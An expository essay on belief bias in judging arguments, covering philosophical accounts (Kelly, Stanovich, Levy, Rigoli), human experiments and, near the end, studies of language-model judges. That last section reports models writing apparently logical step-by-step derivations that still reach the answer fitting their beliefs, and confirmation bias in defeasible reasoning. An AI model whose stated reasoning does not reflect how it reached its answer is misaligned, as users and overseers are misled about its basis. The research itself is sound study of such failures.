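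| When a clean report shows no flaw after | Chance it is still flawed | Likelihood ratio for "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| A careful reading | 17% | 3 |
| A quick reading | 44% | 2 |

Cleo expects the drug to be safe, so she skims the clean report and finds no flaw. She should give it a ratio of 2, but if she forgets that she skimmed it, she may give it a 3, which would be right only if she had read it carefully. She does read an unfavourable report carefully, so if it is flawed, she will probably notice and discard it. Her mistake is to treat finding no flaw while skimming as equal to finding none in a careful reading. If she remembers how closely she read each report and uses the right ratio, she has no reason to expect her reading habits to push her towards her own view.

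The same applies to alternative explanations. Kelly imagines two neighbouring states, one of which has the death penalty and a lower murder rate. A believer in deterrence accepts deterrence as the explanation and looks no further, but an opponent looks for another. If deterrence would produce such a difference 90% of the time and chance alone 50% of the time, the believer's likelihood ratio is 1.8. If the opponent notices that the state with the death penalty is also much richer, and that this would make a lower murder rate 80% likely without any deterrence, the ratio falls to about 1.1.

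Kelly argues that both people can be reasonable, because how confident we should be in an explanation depends on which alternatives we know about. They share the same data, but the opponent also knows of a plausible rival explanation, which counts as evidence in a broader sense. The order in which they encounter evidence still affects what each of them discovers, since an early belief shapes later searches. Kelly doesn't think this violates his principle, which requires only that people with the same total evidence believe the same things, however they acquired that evidence.

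He also doubts that unequal scrutiny is unreasonable in itself. Scientists spend far more effort on results their theories can't explain than on results their theories predict. How long to spend on an argument is a practical question, and the answer may depend on how much time the reader has.

But people who know about their habit have to correct for it. Kelly compares them to someone whose only source on a man called Leopold passes on just the bad news. The listener's low opinion of Leopold is reasonable until they learn about the filtering, and then it has to change. Kelly concludes that people who know how selective scrutiny works should be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from it, especially long-held ones. Cleo would need to remember which reports she skimmed and which she never tried to explain another way.

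An evaluator has another reason to read both sides with equal care. Kelly asks what one person should believe, but teachers and referees compare arguments by different people. Suppose a teacher reads unwelcome essays carefully and welcome ones quickly. At the detection rates above, a student who argues for the unwelcome side is four times as likely to lose marks for the same flaw, which makes the ranking unfair even if every criticism is correct.

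### Priors that rest on evidence and priors that rest on conviction

For the psychologist Keith Stanovich, what matters most is where the prior came from. In *The Bias that Divides Us*, a 2020 Quillette essay based on his 2021 book of the same name, he accepts that people often have to judge how credible new information is, and that it is rational to use what they already know to do so. He calls this knowledge projection. It becomes an irrational myside bias when people instead project a conviction, meaning something they want to be true despite inadequate evidence. Convictions often come with emotional commitment and can derive from values or partisan loyalties.

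His example is a psychology professor evaluating a new study on the heritability of intelligence. The professor knows of good evidence that heritability is substantial, but wishes it were zero. The professor would be using a prior properly by judging the study against an expectation that heritability is above zero, but would be projecting a conviction by judging it against an expectation of zero.

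Stanovich supports this emphasis on beliefs with research on who shows myside bias. Most biases he and his colleagues studied are weaker in people with higher intelligence scores, but myside bias is not. People who show strong myside bias on one topic don't reliably show it on another. He infers that the amount of bias may depend more on the belief than on the person.

Even a well-founded prior can be counted twice. The scientists Stanovich describes risk this when they give a surprising result less weight and their only reason for doubting its source is that the result surprised them.

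When a prior is a conviction, Stanovich advises people to set it to 0.5 before they evaluate new evidence. This would remove both of the effects described earlier that depend on the rater favoring one side. In Baccini and Hartmann's model, a rater at 0.5 perceives the true ratio. When a study's agreement with the rater is treated as a sign of its quality, the effect is proportional to 2p − 1, which is zero when p is 0.5. Both effects return once the first argument moves the rater away from 0.5, so a biased rater who scores several arguments would have to reset the prior before each one.

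The advice also can't apply to every conviction at once. Someone might have strong feelings about whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate, raises it or leaves it unchanged. Only one of these can be true, so their probabilities can't total more than 1, but giving each a probability of 0.5 would make the total 1.5.

In *Is Myside Bias Irrational?*, a review of Stanovich's book, the philosopher Neil Levy (2021) objects that Stanovich never clearly separates honestly formed priors from convictions. Stanovich seems to count all beliefs about values as convictions, but Levy points out that science depends on values too. For instance, researchers designing an experiment have to decide whether missing a real effect would be worse than reporting a false one, and they can't decide that from data alone.

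Levy also sees a regress in the view that a prior is legitimate only when it came from evidence. We can ask what prior the person used to assess that evidence, and so on back to childhood. People's earliest expectations came from some mixture of innate tendencies and upbringing, not from weighing evidence, and Stanovich thinks convictions come from the same sources. Levy suggests Stanovich could reply that enough good evidence will bring people with many different starting points close to the truth, whereas convictions may never respond to evidence. On this reply, a prior is legitimate if evidence has had a chance to change it, regardless of its origin.

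Levy's main objection is that learning from one's group can be a way of responding to evidence, because other people's opinions are evidence even when those people aren't experts. Suppose he adds up a column of numbers and gets 945, then discovers that 28 ten-year-olds have each independently got 944. He should lose confidence in his answer even if he is much better at arithmetic than any of them. Levy argues that when he knows little about a political question, he does better to adopt the view of politicians who share his values than to remain neutral or do his own research. Those politicians probably have better access to experts than he does, and other members of their party could object if they said something implausible.

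Stanovich points out that parties bundle unrelated positions together under electoral pressure, so they are unlikely to be right about everything. Levy agrees but replies that he can't tell which positions are wrong. He also lists complications that could weaken the evidence from people's agreement, such as whether they reached their opinions independently. Agreement among a thousand party members is much weaker evidence if they all repeat one leader than if each looked into the question.

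This dispute depends partly on how often such beliefs are right. If someone holds many party views, each with a probability of 0.7, and 70% of them are true, their average squared error (the Brier score) is 0.21. Resetting them all to 0.5, as Stanovich advises, would raise the error to 0.25. If only 40% are true, the error is 0.33, and resetting would lower it to 0.25. The two policies give the same error when 60% of the views are true.

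Levy's argument is about rationality as well as accuracy, since he thinks people who follow misleading evidence can still be rational. Simpson and Handfield (2025) object to the wider theory in his book *Bad Beliefs*. In a passage Levy quotes in his reply, they accuse him of conflating what it is rational for an individual to believe with what helps a group discover the truth. Levy and Stanovich also continued their exchange in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. Stanovich accused Levy of misreading his book at several points, and Levy accused Stanovich of misreading the review. Stanovich later wrote that they agree on many things but tend to emphasise different issues.

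When people see the same evidence and still disagree, that doesn't settle whether their use of priors is a distortion. Stanovich blames projected convictions for society's failure to converge on the facts, but *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that even ideally rational people with an endless stream of shared evidence can move further apart.

### Wanting a conclusion and believing it

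Stanovich's definition of a conviction combines a weakly supported belief with a wish, but a person can believe one thing and wish for another. Ben thinks the drug is probably harmful, but if his mother takes it, he will hope that it is safe. His prior should reflect his belief, but his hope should not enter any part of the calculation, because the drug's effects and the trial results don't depend on what he hopes.

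Psychologists call the influence of such wishes motivated reasoning, and they disagree about how common it is. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, doesn't try to settle that question but offers a mathematical model of what motivated reasoning would be. The model has two unconscious stages. The mind first works out a posterior by Bayes' rule, using only the prior and the evidence. It then chooses which hypothesis to believe, as if placing a bet, by comparing what it can expect to gain from accepting each one:

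value of accepting H = Σ P(H′|e) × V(H, H′)

V(H, H′) is the value of accepting H when H′ is true, and the sum covers all hypotheses. The conscious belief is the hypothesis with the highest expected value, and confidence is how far that value exceeds the second highest. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because of what we stand to gain if God exists.

Rigoli's example is the head of an oil company, who would give up a lot of profitable business by accepting climate change if it were not real. In one of his simulations, the posterior for climate change is 0.7. Accepting climate change is worth 2 units whether or not it is real, and believing it is a hoax is worth 8 if correct. If wrongly believing it is a hoax is worth nothing, the expected value of that belief is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. This is more than 2, so the person believes climate change is a hoax,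 even though the first stage made it more than twice as likely to be real.

Unlike the prior in Baccini and Hartmann's model, the wish in Rigoli's model doesn't alter the likelihood ratio. Rigoli's executive could correctly judge how strongly a hurricane supports climate change and still refuse to believe in it. Whether an experiment can distinguish a wish from a prior is a separate question. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* reports that critics think researchers studying partisan bias have mistaken rational updating for bias.

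Rigoli's second-stage calculation is a sensible way to choose an action. Suppose a regulator thinks approving a harmful drug would do nine times as much damage as approving a safe one would do good. The regulator should approve the drug only if the probability that it is safe is above 0.9, so at Ada's posterior of 0.8, the regulator should refuse. But Ada should still report 0.8 if asked how likely the drug is to be safe, and a ratio of 4 if asked how well the trials support it. The stakes distort her answer only if she lowers these numbers to justify the refusal.

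Wishes can also be useful when they prompt someone to look for flaws in an argument. Kelly mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly set out to find flaws in arguments against free will because he wanted to be able to conclude that people have it. Nozick's rejection of an argument would be unjustified if the wish led him to exaggerate a flaw, but if it led him to a real one, his reason would be as good as that of someone who was disappointed to find the same flaw.

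### Where each author would find distortion

The authors disagree about what makes a belief effect distorting, partly because they look at different points in the process.

| Author | Distorting | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Baccini and Hartmann | The prior bends the ratio although the rater has learned nothing new about fit | The argument leads the rater to discover that the claim fits their other beliefs |
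| Kelly | The rater dismisses evidence because it conflicts with a belief, or knows that their scrutiny was uneven and doesn't correct for it | The belief prompts a search that finds a real flaw or a plausible rival explanation |
| Stanovich | The rater projects a conviction onto the evidence | The rater projects a belief that rests on evidence |
| Levy | The rater fails to respond to the evidence they have, which includes other people's opinions | The prior came from a group that the rater has reason to trust |

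Rigoli describes how motivation might work without saying how it should, but in his model a person starts to depart from Bayesian inference when the benefits of holding a belief affect whether they adopt it.

These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same rater. Suppose Ben got his prior of 0.1 from his parents, who thought all drugs of this kind were harmful, and has never looked into it himself. Stanovich would probably tell him to start again from 0.5. Levy would ask whether his parents were a reasonable guide to medicines. Kelly would ask how Ben had treated the evidence he came across since then. Baccini and Hartmann's defence would apply only if the trial report had shown him something new about how the claim fits his other beliefs. Their answers affect how probable Ben should think it is that the drug is safe. But a score for support depends on how much more often safe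 drugs pass such trials than unsafe ones, and Ben can't learn that from his parents' low opinion of the drug.

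## How far do people's beliefs move their ratings, and is that bias?

In most experiments, people rate an argument higher when they believe its conclusion, often by more than the difference in ratings between a good argument and a bad one. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the researchers asked people to rate and how a rational person with the same background beliefs would have answered. Most experiments are clear about what people were asked, but don't establish what the rational answer would have been.

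### Syllogisms

The clearest errors come from questions about validity, where the right answer doesn't depend on any belief about the world. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested undergraduates on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises relating three categories. In one, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people don't believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which most people do believe. The instructions were to assume that the premises were true and to say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. Participants accepted these percentages of the arguments:

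| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments with unbelievable ones. For the third, the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that "yes" meant the conclusion followed only from the statements given. Believability still changed the acceptance rate by about 50 percentage points, compared with 36 for validity.

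A rational rater would have ignored believability here. In ordinary life, a false conclusion can show that an argument is invalid if we know its premises are true, because a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. But these participants were only assuming that their premises were true.

Evans and colleagues offer a partial excuse. The invalid conclusions were compatible with the premises, so someone with a loose grasp of logical necessity might see no conflict and feel free to go by belief. That could explain why belief made more difference to invalid arguments than to valid ones. It would still leave these participants answering a different question from the one on the card. (The next section covers similar tests on language models.)

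### The death penalty studies

For the 1979 experiment on the death penalty, Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each read the two conflicting studies of deterrence, along with criticisms of both. One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people. Participants rated how convincing each study was, from −8 to 8:

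| | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, replication | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Opponents, replication | −1.5 | 0.7 |

Rational raters could have given scores like these if they held the beliefs about biased researchers that Jern and colleagues describe. The original data also fit another explanation, Kelly's account of people who look harder at unwelcome evidence. When opponents had seen only the headline result of the study that favoured deterrence, they said it had raised their belief in deterrence by 0.7 points. After they had read the details and criticisms, which gave them faults to point to, they reported a change of −1.0.

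The experiment's best-known claim, that mixed evidence drove the two groups further apart, has held up less well. It relied on participants' own reports of how far their opinions had moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found polarization. The original experiment also had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence on each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), found that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent.

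People can call a study poor and still learn from it. A low rating for an unwelcome study does not prove that the rater used a low likelihood ratio when revising their own belief, so researchers who study learning have to measure it separately.

### Scientists, and students told to ignore agreement

Koehler's two studies from 1993 found that people trained to judge research also gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their beliefs. The raters in the first study were 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences, and the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. In the second, they were practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception.

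Agreement between a study's results and a rater's beliefs affected general judgments, such as overall methodological quality, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. A rational rater could show the same pattern, because Koehler's formal argument is that a result can be evidence of faults the reader can't see. Any effect on the rating of a procedure that the report describes in full is harder to defend.

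In the first experiment of *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), 54 undergraduates rated 14 short arguments, two on each of seven issues. One argument against the death penalty cited the chance of sentencing innocent people to death, and the argument for it cited the certainty that an executed person will never commit another crime. The instructions told participants to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise, and warned that this was different from agreeing with the conclusion. Participants had reported their beliefs four to six weeks earlier, so nobody had just stated a position to defend.

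On five of the seven issues, participants with firm views rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones. They also spent longer reading the unwelcome arguments. When they later listed their thoughts about the conclusions, they raised more objections to the conclusions they rejected. Edwards and Smith infer that people respond to an unwelcome argument by deliberately searching their memory for material against it, and that what they find lowers their rating.

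Only some of that material should affect a rating of support. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty recalls that appeals courts catch most wrongful convictions. This weakens the argument about innocent people, so the supporter should rate it lower. If the supporter recalls instead that executions deter murder, this is a separate reason to keep the death penalty, and the argument about innocent people is as strong as before. In the model, people can search for evidence against the conclusion as well as against the premise. The experiment doesn't show which kind participants relied on, because they listed their thoughts after rating.

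It is also unclear whether people use deliberation to protect conclusions they are motivated to hold, or whether it just makes their judgments more coherent with what they already believe. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) compared these explanations. Its results for arguments against climate change fitted the coherence explanation. Deliberation had no significant effect on judgments of arguments on the other side, and no result uniquely favoured the motivational explanation.

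### Everyday political arguments

*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments that Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann published in *Cognition*. The experiments used longer arguments, of the kind people meet on social media. Participants, recruited online through Prolific, rated eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S.", from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They also rated the quality of arguments about the same topics.

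Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence. One cited the gun homicide rate in the United States, which was 25 times the average of 22 comparable countries. Bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. The researchers first had 49 people compare the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

In the first experiment, participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but their agreement with an argument affected their ratings roughly three times as much as its quality did. The researchers wondered whether stating a belief first had led people to think they should use it, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments before stating any beliefs. The results were the same.

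The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. For each topic, the researchers wrote two arguments that mixed evidence for and against a claim. The two arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave the higher rating to the version whose conclusion matched their own politics.

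Hedrih takes this to confirm that prior beliefs, not the argument, drove the ratings. Mirrored texts rule out differences in style or in the facts cited. But the conclusion is part of an argument, and evidence that supports a claim must count against its denial. Suppose a text gives one finding that gun laws save lives and one that they don't. A left-leaning reader gives the first a likelihood ratio of 3 and the second 1/2, which multiply to 1.5 in favour of gun laws. A right-leaning reader gives them 2 and 1/3, which multiply to 2/3, or 1.5 against. Each should prefer the version that concludes in favour of their own side, even without using a prior for the conclusion.

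Readers could differ this way because they know different things about guns, like Jern and colleagues' two doctors, who disagreed about a patient's blood sugar. They could also differ because their priors have distorted their likelihood ratios. Mirrored texts can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers could partly check by having participants judge each sentence before seeing the text's conclusion, then testing whether belief predicted the final score beyond what those judgments predicted.

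The mixed texts scored higher than the appeals to authority. This surprised Deans-Browne, who told Hedrih that the mixed texts made little sense when read carefully. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result from an experiment with 152 people and includes examples of the texts. The mixed text for legal abortion argues that abortions are safe and protect women's autonomy, but in the middle it warns that they make human life seem disposable. The appeal to authority mainly reports that President Biden supports abortion rights.

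On a Bayesian view, the participants' preference looks sensible. A politician will usually endorse his party's position whether or not it is right, so his endorsement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The mixed text gives real considerations, and a reader can accept them all and still think those in favour outweigh the one against.

A follow-up by Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, made clearer what the ratings should measure. It told 112 Americans to rate each argument from 1 to 6 by how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than mixed ones. Each step up the seven-point belief scale added 0.20 points, so going from one end to the other added 1.2 points. On these figures, people who thought a claim extremely false would rate a good argument for it about half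 a point lower than people who thought it extremely true would rate a mixed one.

The comparison between 1.2 for belief and 0.68 for quality depends partly on the materials. It compares the full range of belief with a fairly mild difference in quality, since the mixed arguments also contained some good evidence. If the bad arguments had been gibberish, quality might have had the larger effect. The belief effect itself doesn't depend on that choice, and it was about the same size for good and mixed arguments.

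A rational rater who followed the instruction would have ignored their prior for the claim, but could still have used other beliefs about what the evidence meant. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues agree that the effect need not be irrational. They tested one possible cause: a welcome argument brings related knowledge to mind, and the reader credits that knowledge to the argument. If so, people should be better at recognising statements from welcome arguments, and more likely to "recognise" agreeable statements they had never seen. In a surprise memory test, belief did not affect memory consistently across the arguments, so the researchers concluded that this mechanism couldn't explain the ratings.

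### When a belief effect counts as bias

Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, argue that psychologists have used the word "bias" too loosely. They trace one distinction back to 1906, when the psychologist Macdougall separated selective attention, which nobody can avoid, from distorted evaluation of what is selected. They count a departure from a norm as a bias in the damaging sense only if it holds on average, holds across a suitable range of cases, and makes judgments less accurate.

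The last condition matters because an estimate that leans in one direction can be more accurate overall than one that doesn't. Suppose arguments for the claims Ada believes really are better than most, with an average quality of 7 out of 10 and a variance of 1. Her impression of any single argument has an error variance of 4, so her mean squared error is 4 if she reports her raw impressions. It falls to 0.8 if she instead reports a weighted average, with a weight of 0.2 on her impression and 0.8 on the average quality of 7.

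Now suppose arguments for the opposite claims average 3, and an experimenter shows her one argument from each side, both of quality 5. She will score them 6.6 and 3.4 on average. Her method works well over the arguments she usually meets, but it does badly on equal pairs like this one, which the experimenter chose to be fair. This defence works only if the arguments on her side really are better on average, which experiments rarely check. Even if they are, whoever wrote the argument that scored 3.4 would have a fair complaint.

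People also make errors that have nothing to do with taking sides. In the 1960s, psychologists told participants that one bag held 60% red chips and 40% blue, that another held the reverse, and that they would see chips drawn from one of the two. If the bags start out equally likely, drawing eight red chips and four blue should raise the probability of the mostly red bag to 0.84. Participants in such experiments generally adjusted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, even though they had no reason to prefer either bag. Hahn and Harris report evidence that people misjudge how informative each draw is and combine several draws badly. A person who responds too little to all evidence will also look stubborn about a political belief, even if they treat welcome and unwelcome evidence alike.

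Peter Ditto and colleagues think partisan ratings are harder to excuse. They combined 51 experiments in which liberals and conservatives judged virtually identical information that either helped or hurt their side. Both groups favoured their own side to a similar degree. Baron and Jost objected that this could be rational updating. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues reply that they had excluded studies that asked only what people believed after reading the information, and kept those that asked how good it was. They argue that prior beliefs may properly affect what people believe after seeing new information, but that judging the information by its fit with those prior beliefs is a different and less rational process. Someone who used no other test would reject all sound evidence against their beliefs.

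Ditto and colleagues are right about a rater who judges an argument only by its fit with prior beliefs, but Koehler's argument allows fit to be one clue among several. In their best examples, there is little hidden quality to infer. In one experiment, people were more willing to accept the same ballot mark as a legitimate vote if it was for their own candidate. In another, they judged the same dirty campaign trick to be worse when the other party used it. Ditto and colleagues concede that people who know little about a policy may reasonably rely on a party they trust, and that rational explanations are hard to exclude completely.

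They also described four results of this type to 401 people, and more than 90% called each one biased. The survey shows how people use the word "biased", but it can't show what is rational.

Few of these experiments can meet the accuracy condition in Hahn and Harris's account. The syllogisms have right answers, so belief clearly made people less accurate on those problems. Nobody knows the correct ratings for the death penalty studies or the political arguments.

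### Messages that should change nothing

Thaler (2020), *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to supply a correct answer on political topics. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions with numerical answers, on matters such as crime, climate change and racial discrimination. For each question, participants gave their median, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their median. The message came either from True News, which was always right, or from Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which had sent it and had to estimate the probability that it was True News.

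By the participant's own account, the two sources were equally likely to send either message:

P("higher"|True News) = P(answer above median) = 1/2

P("higher"|Fake News) = P(answer below median) = 1/2

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from the message. But suppose the researcher had picked the number, and a participant was 80% sure the answer was above it. She would expect "higher" from True News 80% of the time and from Fake News 20% of the time. She would be right to trust a "higher" message more than a "lower" one, but an ordinary experiment on trust in the news might record this as partisan bias.

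Participants thought messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, and it reappeared when Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants a year later. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. If the two political averages were 54.5% and 45.5%, people would have treated a message favouring their party as if it had a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.

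This distortion also made people's judgments less accurate. On the topics where they had a motive, they trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. The design depends on participants reporting their medians honestly and understanding the two sources, and Thaler's checks suggest that dishonest reports or misunderstanding don't explain the result. The experiment shows that a wish can distort a likelihood ratio. But because participants judged anonymous sources and not arguments, it doesn't show how much of the belief effect on arguments comes from wishes.

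### A lower threshold or poorer discrimination

A belief effect can also combine two different changes in how people rate. Raters might see the difference between good and bad arguments as clearly as ever and simply demand less of conclusions they like. Or they might become worse at seeing the difference. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, treats these separately. It assumes that each argument gives the rater an impression of strength that varies randomly, and that the rater accepts the argument if the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions of good and bad arguments follow normal curves with the same spread, then

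discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the proportion of good arguments the rater accepts, F is the proportion of bad arguments the rater accepts, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower c means the rater is more lenient.

Comparing acceptance percentages directly can mislead. A rater with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold accepts 69% of good arguments and 31% of bad ones, a gap of 38 points. With a threshold one unit lower, the same rater accepts 93% and 69%, a gap of only 24 points, even though the rater's ability to tell good arguments from bad hasn't changed.

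For the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, the formulas give a threshold of −0.75 and a discrimination of 0.67 for believable conclusions, compared with 0.41 and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. Participants therefore seem to have been both more lenient and less discerning when the conclusion was believable. The difference in discrimination is less certain because it depends on the assumption of equal spread. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit used confidence ratings to avoid that assumption and concluded that belief affected only the threshold. Other psychologists have questioned how well signal detection suits data on reasoning.

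Political arguments gave a different result. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, divided participants' ratings into high and low and found that participants distinguished good arguments from bad ones better when their beliefs were stronger. When they analysed the full ratings with an ordinary linear model, they found no such change. They think the results may differ because the two methods make different assumptions about how belief and ratings are related.

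Whether a lower threshold is a mistake depends on what evaluators are asked to judge. If accepting an argument means accepting its conclusion, Ben and Cleo should have different thresholds, since he needs a likelihood ratio above 9 and she needs only one above 1/9. If they are asked about validity or support, they should use the same threshold.

Poorer discrimination can also arise without bias. After a clean result, Cleo's probability that the drug is safe should be 0.90 if the result came from the weak trial described earlier and 0.98 if it came from the good one. Ada's should be 0.51 and 0.83. If both report their posteriors with equal random error, Cleo will seem worse at telling the trials apart because her two scores are closer together. If they report support instead, their scores should separate the trials equally well.

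## Do AI judges let what they believe change their ratings?

Language models learn from human writing, so they could easily have picked up people's habit of rating an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. A model's "belief" here means the answer or probability it gives when asked directly about a claim. Syllogisms are the clearest test for this habit in models, as they are in people.

### Syllogisms

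Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models on syllogisms about familiar categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Some conclusions were true ("Some dogs are canines") and others were false ("Some dogs are cats"). Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, called these percentages of the arguments valid:

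| Model | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, answering at once | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning step by step | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, answering at once | 97 | 61 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning step by step | 95 | 93 | 1 | 0 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, the believability of a conclusion changed its acceptance rate by about 35 percentage points on average, compared with about 50 for the people in Evans and colleagues' third experiment. Belief affected people more when the argument was invalid, but it affected both Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B more when the argument was valid. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect to about 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B and 1 point in Qwen3-14B. Any remaining effect is distortion, because the models only had to judge what followed from the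 premises.

Part of the cause may be how models represent validity and truth. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues took a model's average activations when it answered "valid" and subtracted the average when it answered "invalid" to get a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way. The two directions had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between validity and a control concept, whether one category includes another, was only 0.10 to 0.13. Adding the truth direction to a model's activations could make it call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity direction could make it call a false statement true.

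Across the ten models, those with closer directions tended to show larger belief effects. But overlap doesn't have to distort the answer. When Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step, believability hardly affected its answers, even though the similarity was still at least 0.53.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help this much. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias often remained when models reasoned this way, even though they were instructed to ignore plausibility. The models wrote what looked like a logical derivation but still reached the answer that fitted their beliefs.

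Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, compared 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and 46.9 for the worst.

These figures probably overstate the effect of belief. Half the syllogisms used made-up words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, while 58 of the 78 in the "conflict" group were valid. A model that accepted 80% of valid arguments and rejected every invalid one, regardless of content, would show a gap of 10.5 points, and one that rejected everything would show a gap of 52. For some of the 14 models, the gap may therefore partly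 reflect a general tendency to call arguments invalid. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing believable and unbelievable arguments of the same validity.

Software can remove the content from syllogisms. A 2026 competition gave systems 960 syllogisms, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes as balanced for validity and believability. The scoring rule penalised systems whose accuracy depended on content. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, got a perfect score by translating each syllogism into its abstract form and looking it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. This method can't work for the argument that a drug is safe because its trials found no harm, because that argument's strength depends on what the trials could detect.

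### Beliefs recorded before the evidence

For arguments of that kind, a good test would record a judge's belief in a claim, have it rate arguments on both sides, and compare the ratings with a known answer. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using published biological data. A typical hypothesis was that a particular drug makes a particular gene more active in one line of cancer cells. Each model estimated the probability of the hypothesis with no evidence, then updated it after each of up to 16 related results. Dividing the odds after a result by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio the model implicitly assigned to that result.

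The researchers knew which hypotheses later held up, so they could check whether these ratios were the right size. They compared cases in which a model had started from a similar belief, and summarised each model's results as a slope, β. A β of 1 means that a model revises by the right amount on average, while a β of 0.5 means that it multiplies its odds by 16 when it should multiply them by 4. Every model revised too much on average, with β ranging from 0.13 for an untrained open model to 0.89 for a version that the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol fell between the two.

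So the models overreacted to evidence, although on average they moved in the right direction for both supporting and opposing results. They misjudged how strongly the results supported or opposed a claim, but this isn't evidence that their prior beliefs affected their judgment. The method compares cases with similar starting beliefs, so it doesn't show whether a model overreacts more to evidence it already agrees with.

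Igoe and colleagues also tried telling models to start from a prior of 0.5, as Stanovich advises people to do with their convictions. Exactly half the hypotheses were true, so 0.5 was correct on average. The models' probabilities became somewhat more realistic, but the models got worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones, possibly because discarding their original priors meant discarding some real knowledge.

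*DERELAB* (2026) found a different problem, confirmation bias, in reasoning about conclusions that new information can overturn, as when we infer that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, with GPT-5.1 among the models. On one kind of item, GPT-5-mini correctly identified new information as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time, but correctly answered whether the conclusion still held only 20% of the time.

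This is distortion, because the correct answers were known and the models got them wrong. That differs from a case like Cleo's, where a conclusion weakened by a bad trial was still probable. The distortion affected the final answer much more than the judgment of the evidence, so a rubric limited to which way the new information pointed would have missed most of the problem in GPT-5-mini. The bias was smaller in a version of Qwen3-32B that reasoned at length before answering.

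### The expected-update test

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, and researchers then need a sign of distortion that doesn't depend on one. Bayes' rule supplies a candidate, because a Bayesian can't expect, on balance, to revise in a particular direction. If Ben expected the next trial to raise his confidence in a drug on average, he should have raised it already. For a claim C and possible evidence e,

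P(C) = P(e) × P(C|e) + P(¬e) × P(C|¬e)

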